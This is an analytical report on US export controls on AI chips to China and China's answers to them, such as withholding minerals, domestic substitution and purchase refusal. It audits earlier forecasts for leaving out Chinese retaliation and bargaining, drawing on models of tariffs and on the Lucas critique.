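# Retaliation and counter-controls in forecasts of AI technology denial

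## Chip export controls and the ways a state can answer them

Technology denial is a policy of keeping a rival state from obtaining or making a technology. Its main instrument is the export control, a legal rule that forbids an export or requires a government licence for it. In 2019 the United States began using export controls to keep advanced computer chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and in October 2022 it extended the restrictions to all of China. The most important of these chips train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. American officials justify the policy mainly by pointing to the military uses of AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), a study of both countries' controls, reports that Chinese observers came to call the policy a "technology blockade". China's government has responded with measures of its own.

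Each government can hurt the other because chipmaking depends on several chokepoints, which are stages of the supply chain with so few suppliers that one state can cut others off.

### How an AI chip comes to exist

Engineers design an AI chip by laying out billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software. The three leading suppliers of that software have most of their staff in the United States. Most AI chip designers do not own factories. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or firm that makes chips to other firms' designs.

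The foundry works on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. In the process described in Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, one set of machines deposits films of material on the wafer, a lithography machine draws the circuit pattern with light, and other machines etch the pattern in and clean away the residue. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which are about the size of a bus, cost around $150 million each and come only from the Dutch firm ASML. ASML and Japan's Nikon both make the less advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners. These are still important because SMIC, the most advanced Chinese foundry, reportedly used them to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. The nanometre figure refers to a generation of manufacturing, and a lower number means a more advanced one. American and Japanese companies make most of the deposition and etching machines.

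The processor also needs data very quickly, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits right beside it. A step called advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), memory grew from about half of component costs for the four leading American designers of AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

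China's chokepoints lie much further up the chain, in refined minerals. The table compares the two ends of the chain. The chip figures come from Akimitsu (2026), a study in *Artificial Intelligence* of how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is. The rare-earth figure comes from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), and the gallium figure from the U.S. Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026).

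| Stage | Who holds it | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms, mainly in the United States | 74% |
| AI chips, by designer | Nvidia (United States) | 86% |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Most advanced processor manufacturing | Taiwan | 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 100% |
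| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% |
| Rare-earth refining | China | 85% |
| Primary gallium production | China | 99% |

Rare earths are seventeen metals, several of which are used in powerful magnets; gallium is used in some chips and in military electronics. China dominates the supply of both more through refining than through mining. It mines 69% of the world's rare earths, well below its refining share, and gallium has no ore of its own because producers recover it as a by-product of other metals. Akimitsu concludes that the concentration is "built rather than geological", which means that other countries could build refineries too. There are signs of this in rare earths, where China's refining share was still above 90% in 2023. Supply is harder to increase for a by-product such as gallium, whose output depends on how much aluminium and zinc the world processes. As the IEA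 points out, a higher gallium price therefore adds little supply.

### The American controls, 2019 to 2024

Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, was the first large target. On May 16, 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, put the company and 68 affiliates on its Entity List. Anyone who wants to ship American goods, software or technology to a listed organisation needs a licence, which in Huawei's case the bureau would refuse by default. The bureau's notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cited an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking American sanctions on Iran. Huawei could still get chips after the listing because its design arm, HiSilicon, kept designing them with American software and foundries abroad kept making them with American machines.

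In May 2020 the department closed that route with *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, which extended the "foreign direct product rule" to chips that foreign foundries make to Huawei's designs. Under this rule the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign firms produce abroad with American technology, software or tools. It is the main American example of an extraterritorial rule, a control that also binds foreign firms outside the issuing state. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed until August 17, when the department's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) restricted those too. The restrictions forced HiSilicon out of the market for several years.

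The rules of October 7, 2022 targeted China as a whole, whereas earlier controls had targeted one company. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), sorts them into four denials. China could no longer buy the best AI chips. Chinese designers of such chips could no longer have them made abroad, since every foundry in the world relies on American machines. Chinese factories lost access to American equipment and engineers if they made chips beyond certain limits, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set at 14 or 16 nanometres for processors, 18 nanometres for working memory and 128 layers for storage. Chinese toolmakers lost the American components needed to build replacement machines.

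Only the first of these denials concerned what China could buy. News of a ban on chip sales alone had leaked in September 2022, through official letters to Nvidia and its American competitor AMD, and critics immediately objected that it would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had always lacked. The other three denials were meant to stop those designers from taking advantage of the ban. Earlier American policy had tried to keep Chinese chipmaking about two generations behind. The new policy, which CSIS described as "strangling with an intent to kill," aimed to push it back from the level it had already reached.

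Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips, so a designer could slow the links and sell the chip without a licence. On October 17, 2023, the government announced changes that mostly closed ways around the 2022 rule. It dropped the test for links and added a limit on "performance density", roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. The same package, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), covered more kinds of manufacturing equipment and required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or parent in China.

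On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced new controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software, along with 140 additions to the Entity List (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). Two new extraterritorial rules covered foreign-made machines, in some cases because they contained even one American chip. The government said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI for warfare and to impair its effort to build its own chip industry. Exporters did not have to comply with the memory controls until December 31, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped some 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that month.

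Allies took part in the controls because the United States makes no EUV scanners. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that Washington claimed authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls, and that Japan also restricted some lithography machines.

The legal text of the December 2024 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), describes them as a way to counter China's response to the existing limits on equipment. China had responded by paying for research, building alternative suppliers and funding its own toolmakers. The 2020 rules against Huawei had a similar origin, so for much of this period American officials were reacting to China's responses to earlier controls.

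### Four answers to a denial policy

Retaliation is a measure a state takes to penalise another state for an earlier measure. A counter-control is a type of retaliation in which a state responds to another's export control or trade measure with an export control of its own. China's Export Control Law of October 2020 provides a legal basis for counter-controls by authorising countermeasures against any country that "abuses" export controls to harm China's security or interests. China also claims the right to apply the law outside its borders, much as the United States does with its own export controls.

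A state under technology denial has four main answers open to it, and not all of them are retaliation.

It can withhold materials. China has done so with gallium and germanium since 2023 and with rare earths since 2025.

A state can replace denied imports with home production, which economists call domestic substitution. It can do this without meaning to hurt anyone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the third round of China's national chip fund to invest more than $47 billion. The foreign controls also helped China's effort, because factories that could not get the best foreign tools had a reason to develop and buy Chinese ones.

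A state can answer export controls with purchase refusal, which means banning or discouraging the purchase of a foreign product that is still on offer. Until 2023, China usually applied economic pressure this way. The Carnegie Endowment lists undeclared import bans on Norwegian salmon in 2010, Philippine bananas in 2012, Canadian canola in 2019, and Australian barley and wine in 2021. Refusing foreign chips can also serve to reserve the home market for Chinese producers, which was hardly a purpose of the salmon ban.

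Finally, a state can restrict exports of its own technology. In December 2023 China banned exports of the machinery for making rare-earth magnets. This differs from withholding the magnets or the metals. A country cut off from magnets can try to make its own, and a ban on the machinery slows that effort, just as American equipment controls are meant to slow Chinese chipmaking.

Smuggling and evasion belong in a separate category because they are private or covert ways around the controls. After the United States barred Intel in 2015 from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university, the university kept getting them through shell companies. The four answers above are state policy, even when the government publishes no rule, as with the import bans.

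### What a forecast of denial predicts

Forecasters of a denial policy's effects usually predict one or more of three quantities. One is the rival's capability, meaning how many advanced chips China can buy or make by a given date, how good they are, and what AI systems it can train with them. Both objectives Washington named in December 2024 concern this capability. Among the ways a state can respond to controls, domestic substitution affects it most directly.

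Export controls also impose costs on the denying side, some of them even without retaliation. Nvidia held an estimated 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022, so a ban on its best chips was bound to lose it revenue. Licensing adds to the cost. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, 54% said that they had lost business to licence delays. If the target state retaliates by refusing to buy, more sales are lost. If it withholds materials, it can halt production, and the price of the materials is a poor guide to that harm. When an input makes up a share *θ* of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by only *θ* times 1%. Rare earths account for less than 1% of a car's value, according to the IEA, so even if their price doubled, the car would cost less than 1% more to make. But a carmaker cannot finish a car without magnets, and some carmakers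 cut or suspended production in 2025 because they had none. Akimitsu concludes that the threat from a chokepoint lies in losing the input, and hardly at all in its price.

Finally, a forecast must estimate how long the policy will last. A prediction of Chinese chip output in 2030 depends on which rules are in force until then, and that is less obvious than it once was. Governments traditionally did not bargain over export controls because they considered them security matters. In 2025 the United States relaxed some of its controls in exchange for Chinese licences to export rare earths. Withholding materials can therefore shorten a policy as well as make it more expensive.

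The four answers therefore affect different things, and some affect two at once. Refusing to buy American chips reduces American firms' sales and gives Chinese chipmakers customers, but it also leaves Chinese AI developers with worse chips in the meantime. A ban on exporting magnet-making machinery has little effect on Chinese chip output, but it can prolong the other side's dependence on Chinese magnets, and so how long China can usefully threaten to withhold them.

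## What the forecasts assumed about China's response

A fixed-policy forecast estimates a measure's effects by assuming that the rival government keeps the policy it had before the measure. Few forecasters of the chip controls held Chinese policy fixed in every respect. Most expected China to spend more on its own chip industry, and several expected smuggling. But forecasters included only some of the responses they expected in their calculations, and they had a blind spot where they discussed a response in the text without adjusting their numbers for it. For example, a revenue loss calculated as if rare earths kept flowing is still a fixed-policy estimate, even if the analyst warns that China might ration them.

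A forecast's date also matters, because forecasters who wrote before July 2023 had no example of China restricting mineral exports in answer to foreign technology controls. That month, China announced its first such restrictions, on gallium and germanium.

### Forecasts from before July 2023

*How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, a March 2020 study by Varas and Varadarajan of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), estimated how much business American chipmakers could lose. The chipmakers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, commissioned the study. The model splits the market into 32 kinds of chip and applies rules about how readily Chinese customers would change suppliers. For example, it assumes that if a non-American supplier already had 10% of the world market for a kind of chip, Chinese customers would replace at least half of what they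 bought from American suppliers.

The forecast had two scenarios, both covering the next three to five years. In the milder one, the United States kept its existing restrictions on Huawei and other listed companies, and China imposed no further tariffs on American chips. American firms lost 8 percentage points of world market share and 16% of their revenue, partly because Chinese companies that were not yet on the list switched suppliers as a precaution. In the other scenario, the United States banned all chip sales to Chinese customers. American firms' market share fell 18 points, from 48% to 30%, and their revenue fell 37%.

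Here Varas and Varadarajan did allow for retaliation, assuming that China would ban American software and devices such as phones, PCs and data-centre equipment. China's ban barely affects the result, though. The 37% loss comes to $83 billion on 2018 sales. The American ban itself cuts off $62 billion in sales, and American chipmakers lose another $25 billion because lower revenue leads them to do less research, which loses them customers elsewhere. China's ban on devices is counted separately, as part of the change in Chinese device makers' world sales. That change gains American chipmakers $4 billion, since Chinese brands would lose more sales abroad than they won at home.

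Neither scenario has China withhold materials. The model moves sales from one country's suppliers to another's, and no factory in it stops for lack of an input. It also assumes that American policy would continue to let China buy from Asian and European suppliers that used American tools. The US began blocking those sales to Huawei two months later.

Khan and Flynn forecast Chinese capability in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They argued that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to sell China chipmaking equipment, China would find it "nearly impossible" for the foreseeable future to build advanced chip factories or even keep them running. Their summary describes China's response as state investment of tens of billions of dollars, which they expected to fail without foreign machines. They gave no probability or end date, and the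 three governments have never fully met the condition. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen of the research firm Rhodium Group, pointed out that Japanese and Dutch firms could still service the machines they had installed in Chinese factories. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips therefore do not refute Khan and Flynn, because SMIC makes them on foreign machines.

The same summary contains a prediction that equipment makers would lose little or no revenue in the long run, because chip factories would move to democracies. This prediction was more vulnerable to retaliation, since factories in Taiwan or the United States also need Chinese materials.

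Daly and Schneider (2021), in *Will China Retaliate Against U.S. Chip Sanctions?*, explained that chip factories everywhere use high-purity gases and specialty chemicals from Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany, and that the makers of those chemicals need Chinese rare earths. Daly, a former chip-industry executive, and Schneider, who hosts a podcast on China, thought China could quickly halt chip production around the world by rationing rare earths. They wrote that it could also withhold chip packaging and testing, block mergers between foreign chip firms, shut companies out of its market, or take Taiwan.

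Yet they expected Beijing to make only "a few limited examples", because China still needed foreign investment and technology, and a direct attack on the chip industry would hurt China itself. They thought the most likely target was a company that sold mainly to other businesses and had a Chinese competitor ready to replace it. Micron, the American memory maker that Beijing investigated in 2023 and then banned from critical infrastructure, roughly fits this description.

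Daly and Schneider also suggested that Beijing would become less restrained if the United States treated many more Chinese companies as it had treated Huawei, or persuaded other countries to join in. Both had happened by the spring of 2023, and the gallium and germanium restrictions came in July. This conditional prediction has held up well, but it had no probability or date attached, so nobody could use it in an estimate of costs. Daly and Schneider themselves quoted BCG's figure of 37% for the cost of full decoupling.

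In October 2022 Gregory Allen of CSIS expected China to resist the new American rules through evasion and investment. For example, Chinese cloud companies might order 10% more chips than they needed for their data centres abroad and smuggle the surplus into China. Chinese factories had already been buying equipment far beyond normal demand in anticipation of the controls, and Shenzhen's government was subsidising alternatives to American design software. Allen also considered the possibility of an all-Chinese supply chain using pirated software and older machines, but judged that the rules were designed to prevent it.

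Allen also worried that China might gain leverage over the older chips still used in cars and washing machines, which had recently run short. This came close to predicting a counter-control, with China controlling the chokepoint, but Allen did not mention minerals. Allen called the rules a "devastating blow" to China's makers of advanced chips, again without giving a date or a probability.

Six months later, China had still done little in public. *U.S. computer chip controls threaten China's tech ambitions* (McDonald 2023), an Associated Press report of April 4, described China's leaders as struggling to find a way to retaliate without harming their own industries, which bought more than $300 billion worth of foreign chips a year. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had opened the Micron investigation, hours after Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment.

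Handel Jones, a consultant McDonald interviewed, said that Chinese industries would "hit a wall" in 2025 or 2026 if they could not get better chips or the tools to make them. He also expected China to retaliate by withholding electric-car batteries from the United States. China did restrict exports three months later, but it started with gallium and germanium.

### Forecasts from after July 2023

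By early 2025 forecasters had several Chinese export controls to draw on. China had followed the gallium and germanium restrictions with tighter licensing for high-end graphite and the ban on magnet-making technology. On December 3, 2024 it imposed what the Carnegie Endowment calls its first outright ban on exporting certain minerals to the United States.

Less than three months after that ban, Goujon and colleagues set out to test what American AI policy took for granted. They identified five assumptions:

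- Chip controls would throttle Chinese chip production.
- The controls would confine Chinese AI to its home market.
- The United States could use its dominance to make other countries depend on its technology.
- It could stop rivals from free-riding on its investment in advanced models.
- Energy demand would grow as fast as demand for AI.

Goujon and colleagues look closely at Chinese chipmakers' efforts under the first of these assumptions. They describe how factories reach 7 nanometres by passing each wafer through older machines several times, and they cite press reports that SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its line for Huawei's AI processors from 20% to 40%. But none of the five assumptions concerns whether China would keep selling minerals or buying American chips.

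In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated who would own and use the world's AI computing power through the end of 2027. It is a supporting study for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a research group. It projected that the world total would grow tenfold while China's share stayed at about 12%. When readers objected that the scenario underrated China, the group replied in a post, estimating that China had about 15% of advanced AI chips and the United States 75%. It expected these shares to change little through 2027.

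These numbers include several Chinese responses. China keeps smuggling chips about as successfully as before, and SMIC makes more chips at home, though the group did not expect significant quantities until the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if Washington enforced the controls strictly. China also steals American algorithms and gathers two-thirds of its chips into one national project. That project would have 10% of the world's computing power, compared with 15–20% for the leading American one, and China would stay three to six months behind.

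The group was right to take smuggling seriously. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's, which implies that China held about 9% of the world's total, somewhat less than either forecast.

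The post considers two futures for American policy, one in which Washington keeps enforcing the controls badly and one in which it tightens them. It includes neither a Chinese mineral cut-off nor a Chinese refusal to buy American chips. Washington instead relaxed some of the controls later in 2025 in exchange for rare earths. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has since fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

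*Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, returned to BCG's question. It estimates that if American firms lost every Chinese customer, they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, roughly a quarter of their revenue, and cut research by about $14 billion. To work out who gains, the model removes the United States from the market for each type of chip, increases everyone else's share in proportion, and extends the results at past growth rates. After ten years, Chinese firms have about 7% of the world market in the model, compared with about 6% without decoupling.

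In their BCG study, Varas and Varadarajan put the long-run figure for Chinese firms after a similar ban at more than 30%. Some of the gap is due to timing, since they set no date for that figure and noted that South Korea and Taiwan had taken 15 to 20 years to lead their parts of the industry. The two studies' assumptions about China also differ. Varas and Varadarajan assume China invests heavily until it can meet about 85% of its own demand, whereas ITIF assumes Chinese firms gain a fixed share of what American firms lose.

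ITIF writes that Chinese firms with more revenue would spend more on research and could close the technological gap. Its model omits these effects, and Chinese firms' share of the world market falls from 7.5% five years after decoupling to 7.3% after ten. ITIF also cites the Micron ban as an example of how China can shut American firms out. It does not consider that China could cut off mineral exports, although some carmakers had suspended production that year for lack of Chinese magnets.

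The table sorts the responses by whether they shaped the prediction.

| Forecast | Prediction | Shaped the prediction | Only in the text | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varas and Varadarajan, March 2020 | A full ban costs US chipmakers 37% of revenue within three to five years | Substitution; Chinese ban on US software and devices | None | Cut-off of materials |
| Khan and Flynn, 2020 | Advanced Chinese chip factories "nearly impossible" without foreign equipment; no end date | State investment | None | Any retaliation (in the summary) |
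| Daly and Schneider, July 2021 | A few limited acts of retaliation; no date | Selective action against foreign firms | Rare-earth rationing; packaging plants; Taiwan | Controls on Chinese technology |
| CSIS, October 2022 | Devastating blow to China's advanced chipmakers; no date | Home production with older tools | Smuggling; stockpiling; leverage from older chips | Cut-off of minerals; purchase refusal |
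| McDonald, April 2023 | Chinese industries "hit a wall" in 2025 or 2026 (Jones) | Home toolmaking | Micron investigation; withholding of batteries | Cut-off of minerals |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | China keeps about 15% of advanced AI chips through 2027 | Smuggling; home production | Pooling of chips; theft of algorithms | Cut-off of minerals; purchase refusal |
| ITIF, November 2025 | US firms lose $77 billion in year one; Chinese firms hold about 7% of the market after ten years | Chinese firms take a fixed slice of lost US sales | Micron ban; faster Chinese research | Cut-off of minerals |

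### What crowds and economists had to answer

Crowd forecasting platforms, which combine many people's estimates of the chance of a precisely defined event, could have supplied the probability that Daly and Schneider lacked. The archive of one such platform, INFER, which later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, includes a question from December 2020 on how many of five leading Chinese chipmakers would come under new American export controls during 2021. The 88 participants gave a 64% chance to zero, which proved correct. Related questions covered American exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, Chinese imports of both, and how much of the leading toolmakers' revenue came from China. Retaliation could have shown up in those figures only indirectly, for instance as a fall in Chinese purchases.

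In March 2023, INFER asked forecasters whether American allies would join the US export controls on China. Frick (2023), in *Will U.S. allies go along with new export controls on China?*, reported that the crowd saw a 57% chance that Japan would announce by the end of the month that it was joining, compared with 58% for the Netherlands and 25% for South Korea. China's possible anger came up as a reason for allies to hesitate, and one participant remarked that none of them wanted to antagonise a country whose trade they relied on. Forecasters did not have to estimate how China would respond if the allies joined. These questions are a small part of INFER's archive, so they do not show whether it ever asked about Chinese retaliation.

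The Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked a panel of American economists broader questions in its poll *Chip War*. The poll dates from late August 2025 at the earliest, since the write-up mentions the US government's stake in Intel. With answers weighted by confidence, 57% were uncertain whether export controls would contribute substantially to maintaining American dominance of the chip industry over the next ten years, and more of the rest disagreed than agreed. The panel was more confident that the controls would substantially increase China's presence in the industry. On that question, 5% strongly agreed, 58% agreed, 33% were uncertain and 4% disagreed.

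Several economists took a Chinese response into account in comments that the Clark Center published. Ivan Werning of MIT thought the controls would probably work in the short term but was much less sure about the next ten years, because of "the response and investment by China". David Autor, also of MIT, took China's new restrictions on Nvidia chips as proof that it had decided to end its dependence on American technology. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale disagreed with the majority. Goldberg's own research suggested that past controls had slowed China down, and that if China did come to dominate the industry, it would be in spite of them. Two Chicago economists doubted that the controls made much difference to China's rise, which they expected anyway. These economists wrote about investment, substitution or purchases, and none of them mentioned minerals, although China had restricted rare earths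 more than four months earlier.

### The pattern, and whether hindsight produced it

Forecasters adjusted their numbers for Chinese responses that affected how many chips China would have or who would sell them, but none did so for a cut-off of materials, in either 2020 or 2025. One likely reason is that modellers can extend past trends in market shares, smuggling and factory output. A mineral ban depends on a decision in Beijing, and before 2023 there was little to extrapolate from. Even after the first restrictions, Trivium China's *Gaming out China's next export controls on critical minerals* noted that there were "very few models" for anticipating the next ones.

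The omission did little harm to forecasts of Chinese capability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres. Even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's output, it puts Huawei at about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. This is broadly what Khan and Flynn, as well as Allen, had led readers to expect. The omission did more harm to forecasts of costs and of how long the policy would last. BCG and ITIF left out the possibility that production would stop for lack of materials, and the AI Futures Project left out the chance that Washington would trade away some of the controls.

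A defender of these forecasters could object that the audit starts from what China did and then looks for it in old papers. In 2020 China had many possible moves, and leaving out the one it eventually made was not necessarily careless. Until 2023 it usually applied pressure by refusing imports, so BCG's assumption that it would ban American software and devices was a reasonable guess. Seven prominent works also cannot show what share of all forecasters missed the mineral controls, and two of the seven were meant to measure lost sales, a narrower task than predicting a trade conflict.

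This defence is mostly right for work from before July 2023, though Daly and Schneider had identified rare earths as one of China's levers simply by asking what levers it had. It is much weaker for later work, because warnings had been published by then. Trivium China, writing some time after December 2023, thought that China and the West might be on the edge of a "critical minerals trade war" and that all signs pointed to more controls in the year ahead. Combs (2025) told a US congressional commission that the rare-earth restrictions of April 2025 were consistent with China's behaviour over several years. China had matched American tariffs exactly, but equal tariffs hurt it more because it sells more to the United States than it buys. It made up the difference with other measures, chiefly the restrictions on seven rare earths.

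That explanation also helps the forecasters, since someone predicting the effects of chip controls can hardly be blamed for not predicting a tariff war. The Swedish National China Centre's *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025) likewise treats the 2023–24 controls on gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony as primarily a response to American technology restrictions, and the 2025 controls as primarily a tool in the trade war. On this reading, only the earlier controls count against forecasts of how China would respond to the chip rules, though the 2025 rare-earth controls still count against forecasts of how long those rules would last.

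## How a fixed-policy assumption distorts a forecast

Suppose the United States imposes an export control, *x*, and someone wants to predict an outcome, *Y*, such as China's computing power in 2030. A fixed-policy forecast is *Y*(*x*, *r*₀), where *r*₀ is China's policy before the control.

An official deciding whether to impose the control needs a different number, because Beijing could respond in several ways. To get it, the forecaster multiplies the outcome under each possible Chinese policy *r* by the probability that Beijing would choose that policy once the control is in force, and adds up the results:

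Expected *Y* = Σ *P*(*r* | *x*) × *Y*(*x*, *r*)

The response function, *P*(*r* | *x*), gives the probability that a state adopts policy *r* when its rival does *x*. A fixed-policy forecast in effect gives *r*₀ a probability of 1. Its error is the sum, over all the other policies, of *P*(*r* | *x*) × [*Y*(*x*, *r*) − *Y*(*x*, *r*₀)]. Leaving out a response therefore adds little error if the response is very improbable or would hardly change the outcome. But an unlikely response can still matter a great deal if it would stop factories.

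The same sum appears in adversarial risk analysis, a method for making decisions against an intelligent opponent. Banks, Gallego and colleagues report in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) that the probability of each of the opponent's actions is the hardest input to obtain. In their simplest case, neither side sees the other's choice before acting, so these probabilities do not depend on what the defender does. Export controls are public, so Beijing can read them before it responds. The model in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) fits this case better because the analyst estimates the opponent's behaviour separately for each decision the defender might take. A narrow control and a broad one need separate estimates of Beijing's response, since the broad one may provoke Beijing more.

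### The Lucas critique

Past behaviour can be a poor guide to how people will respond to a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and his argument is now called the Lucas critique. Economists of the time used past data to estimate how much consumers spend or firms invest, then used those relations to simulate new policies. But the relations describe choices people made under the old policy, based partly on what they expected to happen. A new policy changes people's expectations and therefore their choices, so the old relations can break down. One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier researchers had in effect assumed that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. If firms instead expect it to last about a year and return only after about five, they hurry to buy while they can, and Lucas calculated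 that the credit's effect is then roughly 4.5 times as large.

Before the controls, Chinese chip factories could count on getting foreign tools, so a forecaster who extends the rate at which they bought Chinese tools then will underestimate domestic substitution. Buyers can also rush to buy before controls take effect, as with the large shipments of memory to China in December 2024, just before the new controls.

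Lucas also argued that people's responses to a policy become predictable when it follows a rule they understand, and he was pessimistic about predicting responses to policies decided case by case. The American controls have been closer to a series of separate decisions, several of them meant to close gaps in the previous one. China's reaction to one round is therefore weak evidence about its reaction to the next, and a forecaster has to rely partly on judgement.

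The critique needs extending here because Lucas wrote about consumers and firms, which mostly adapt to policy without trying to change it. Beijing, however, can respond in order to make Washington back down. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, proposed treating policy as something governments choose, which can improve forecasts. Under that approach, neither *x* nor *r* is fixed.

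### Substitution

Domestic substitution shrinks the capability gap that a control opens. The best estimate of how much such adaptation can matter comes from China's own export limits. After a territorial dispute with Japan in 2010, China tightened its limits on rare-earth exports, and world prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found a surge of patents outside China for ways to use less rare earth or none. Manufacturing industries that relied heavily on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries in the same country.

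Alfaro and colleagues also built a model of world trade and ran it twice, once letting firms develop new technology in response and once holding technology fixed. With technology fixed, GDP losses outside China were about three times larger, and China's welfare gain, measured by consumption, was 0.120% instead of 0.030%. A Chinese official who assumed that foreign firms would not adapt would therefore have overestimated the benefit to China about fourfold. The model does not include foreign governments' responses, so it measures only part of what a fixed-policy forecast omits. Chips may also be harder to replace than rare earths.

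A forecaster can make the opposite mistake by treating all Chinese domestic production as a response to the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China's national chip fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, years before the controls, and that China made its greatest progress in sectors that the controls did not cover. China would have invested a good deal even without the controls, so the correction should include only the extra production that they cause.

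### Retaliation

A fixed-policy forecast counts the costs of retaliation as zero, and those costs can change which policy looks best. Tariffs show this clearly because modellers have published estimates with and without retaliation. *The US Revenue Implications of President Trump’s 2025 Tariffs* (McKibbin and Shuetrim, 2025) estimates the net revenue the United States would raise over ten years by increasing tariffs on all imported goods by 10, 15 or 20 percentage points. In one version no other country responds, and in the other every country puts the same tariff on American goods. The Tax Foundation (2025), an American think tank, ran the same three rates through its own model.

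| Tariff increase | McKibbin and Shuetrim, no retaliation | McKibbin and Shuetrim, full retaliation | Tax Foundation, no retaliation | Tax Foundation, full retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | $2,456 billion | $1,575 billion | $1,721 billion | $1,443 billion |
| 15 points | $3,189 billion | $1,508 billion | $2,242 billion | $1,841 billion |
| 20 points | $3,618 billion | $791 billion | $2,556 billion | $2,040 billion |

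In McKibbin and Shuetrim's model, the highest tariff raises the most money if no country retaliates and the least if all do. In the Tax Foundation's model, retaliation lowers revenue at every tariff rate but doesn't change how the rates rank by revenue. The models differ in *Y*(*x*, *r*), the revenue from tariff *x* given retaliation *r*, so estimating the probability of retaliation would not resolve the difference.

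Where retaliation changes the ranking of the tariffs, the best one depends on how likely retaliation is. Suppose that either every country retaliates or none does, and that the chance of retaliation is the same at all three tariff rates. On McKibbin and Shuetrim's figures, the 20-point tariff raises the most on average if that chance is below about 37%, and the 10-point tariff does only if it is above about 92%. In between, the 15-point tariff is best, but an official who looked only at the two extreme cases would never choose it because it is not the best in either.

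Modellers who assumed that every country would retaliate against US tariffs, instead of none, would still have been wrong. By July 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Trump reaps 50bn tariff haul as world chickens out* (2025), China had retaliated more heavily than any other country and Canada had done so to a limited extent, while some other trading partners had decided against it during negotiations. The Cato Institute's *Why Isn't the World Retaliating against US Tariffs?* also reports that nearly all of America's trading partners showed restraint.

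### Bargaining

A forecaster can predict both governments' first moves correctly and still go wrong by assuming that the policy will last. Khor (2026), a former chief economist of AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, describes such an error in *The Tariff War That Wasn’t*. AMRO had forecast that the American tariffs of April 2025 would cost Southeast Asian economies 0.5 to 1 percentage points of GDP, but the region still grew by about 4.4% that year. Khor attributes the error to economists having learned to model policy "as fixed parameters rather than negotiating tactics". Washington had threatened tariffs of 30 to 50%, but the negotiated rates were 19 to 20%. Khor also credits an investment boom in AI and green technology and lower interest rates in the region, so bargaining accounts for only part of the error.

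A rival with something to trade can bargain over export controls in the same way, as happened in 2025 when Washington relaxed controls in exchange for rare earths. The think tank IFP argues that such concessions would probably encourage China to escalate again to win more. If so, each concession also makes the remaining controls less likely to last.

Sanctions offer a rough comparison. *The Termination of International Sanctions*, from the German research institute GIGA, describes a dataset of almost 400 cases that began between 1990 and 2018. Governments had lifted more than 74% of them by 2018, but less than a third of all cases ended with the target fully giving in, so many sanctions ended without achieving their full aim. These figures do not give the chance that a sanction survives a given year, because the cases began at different times. Many of the targets also had much less leverage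 than China does.

### A five-year example

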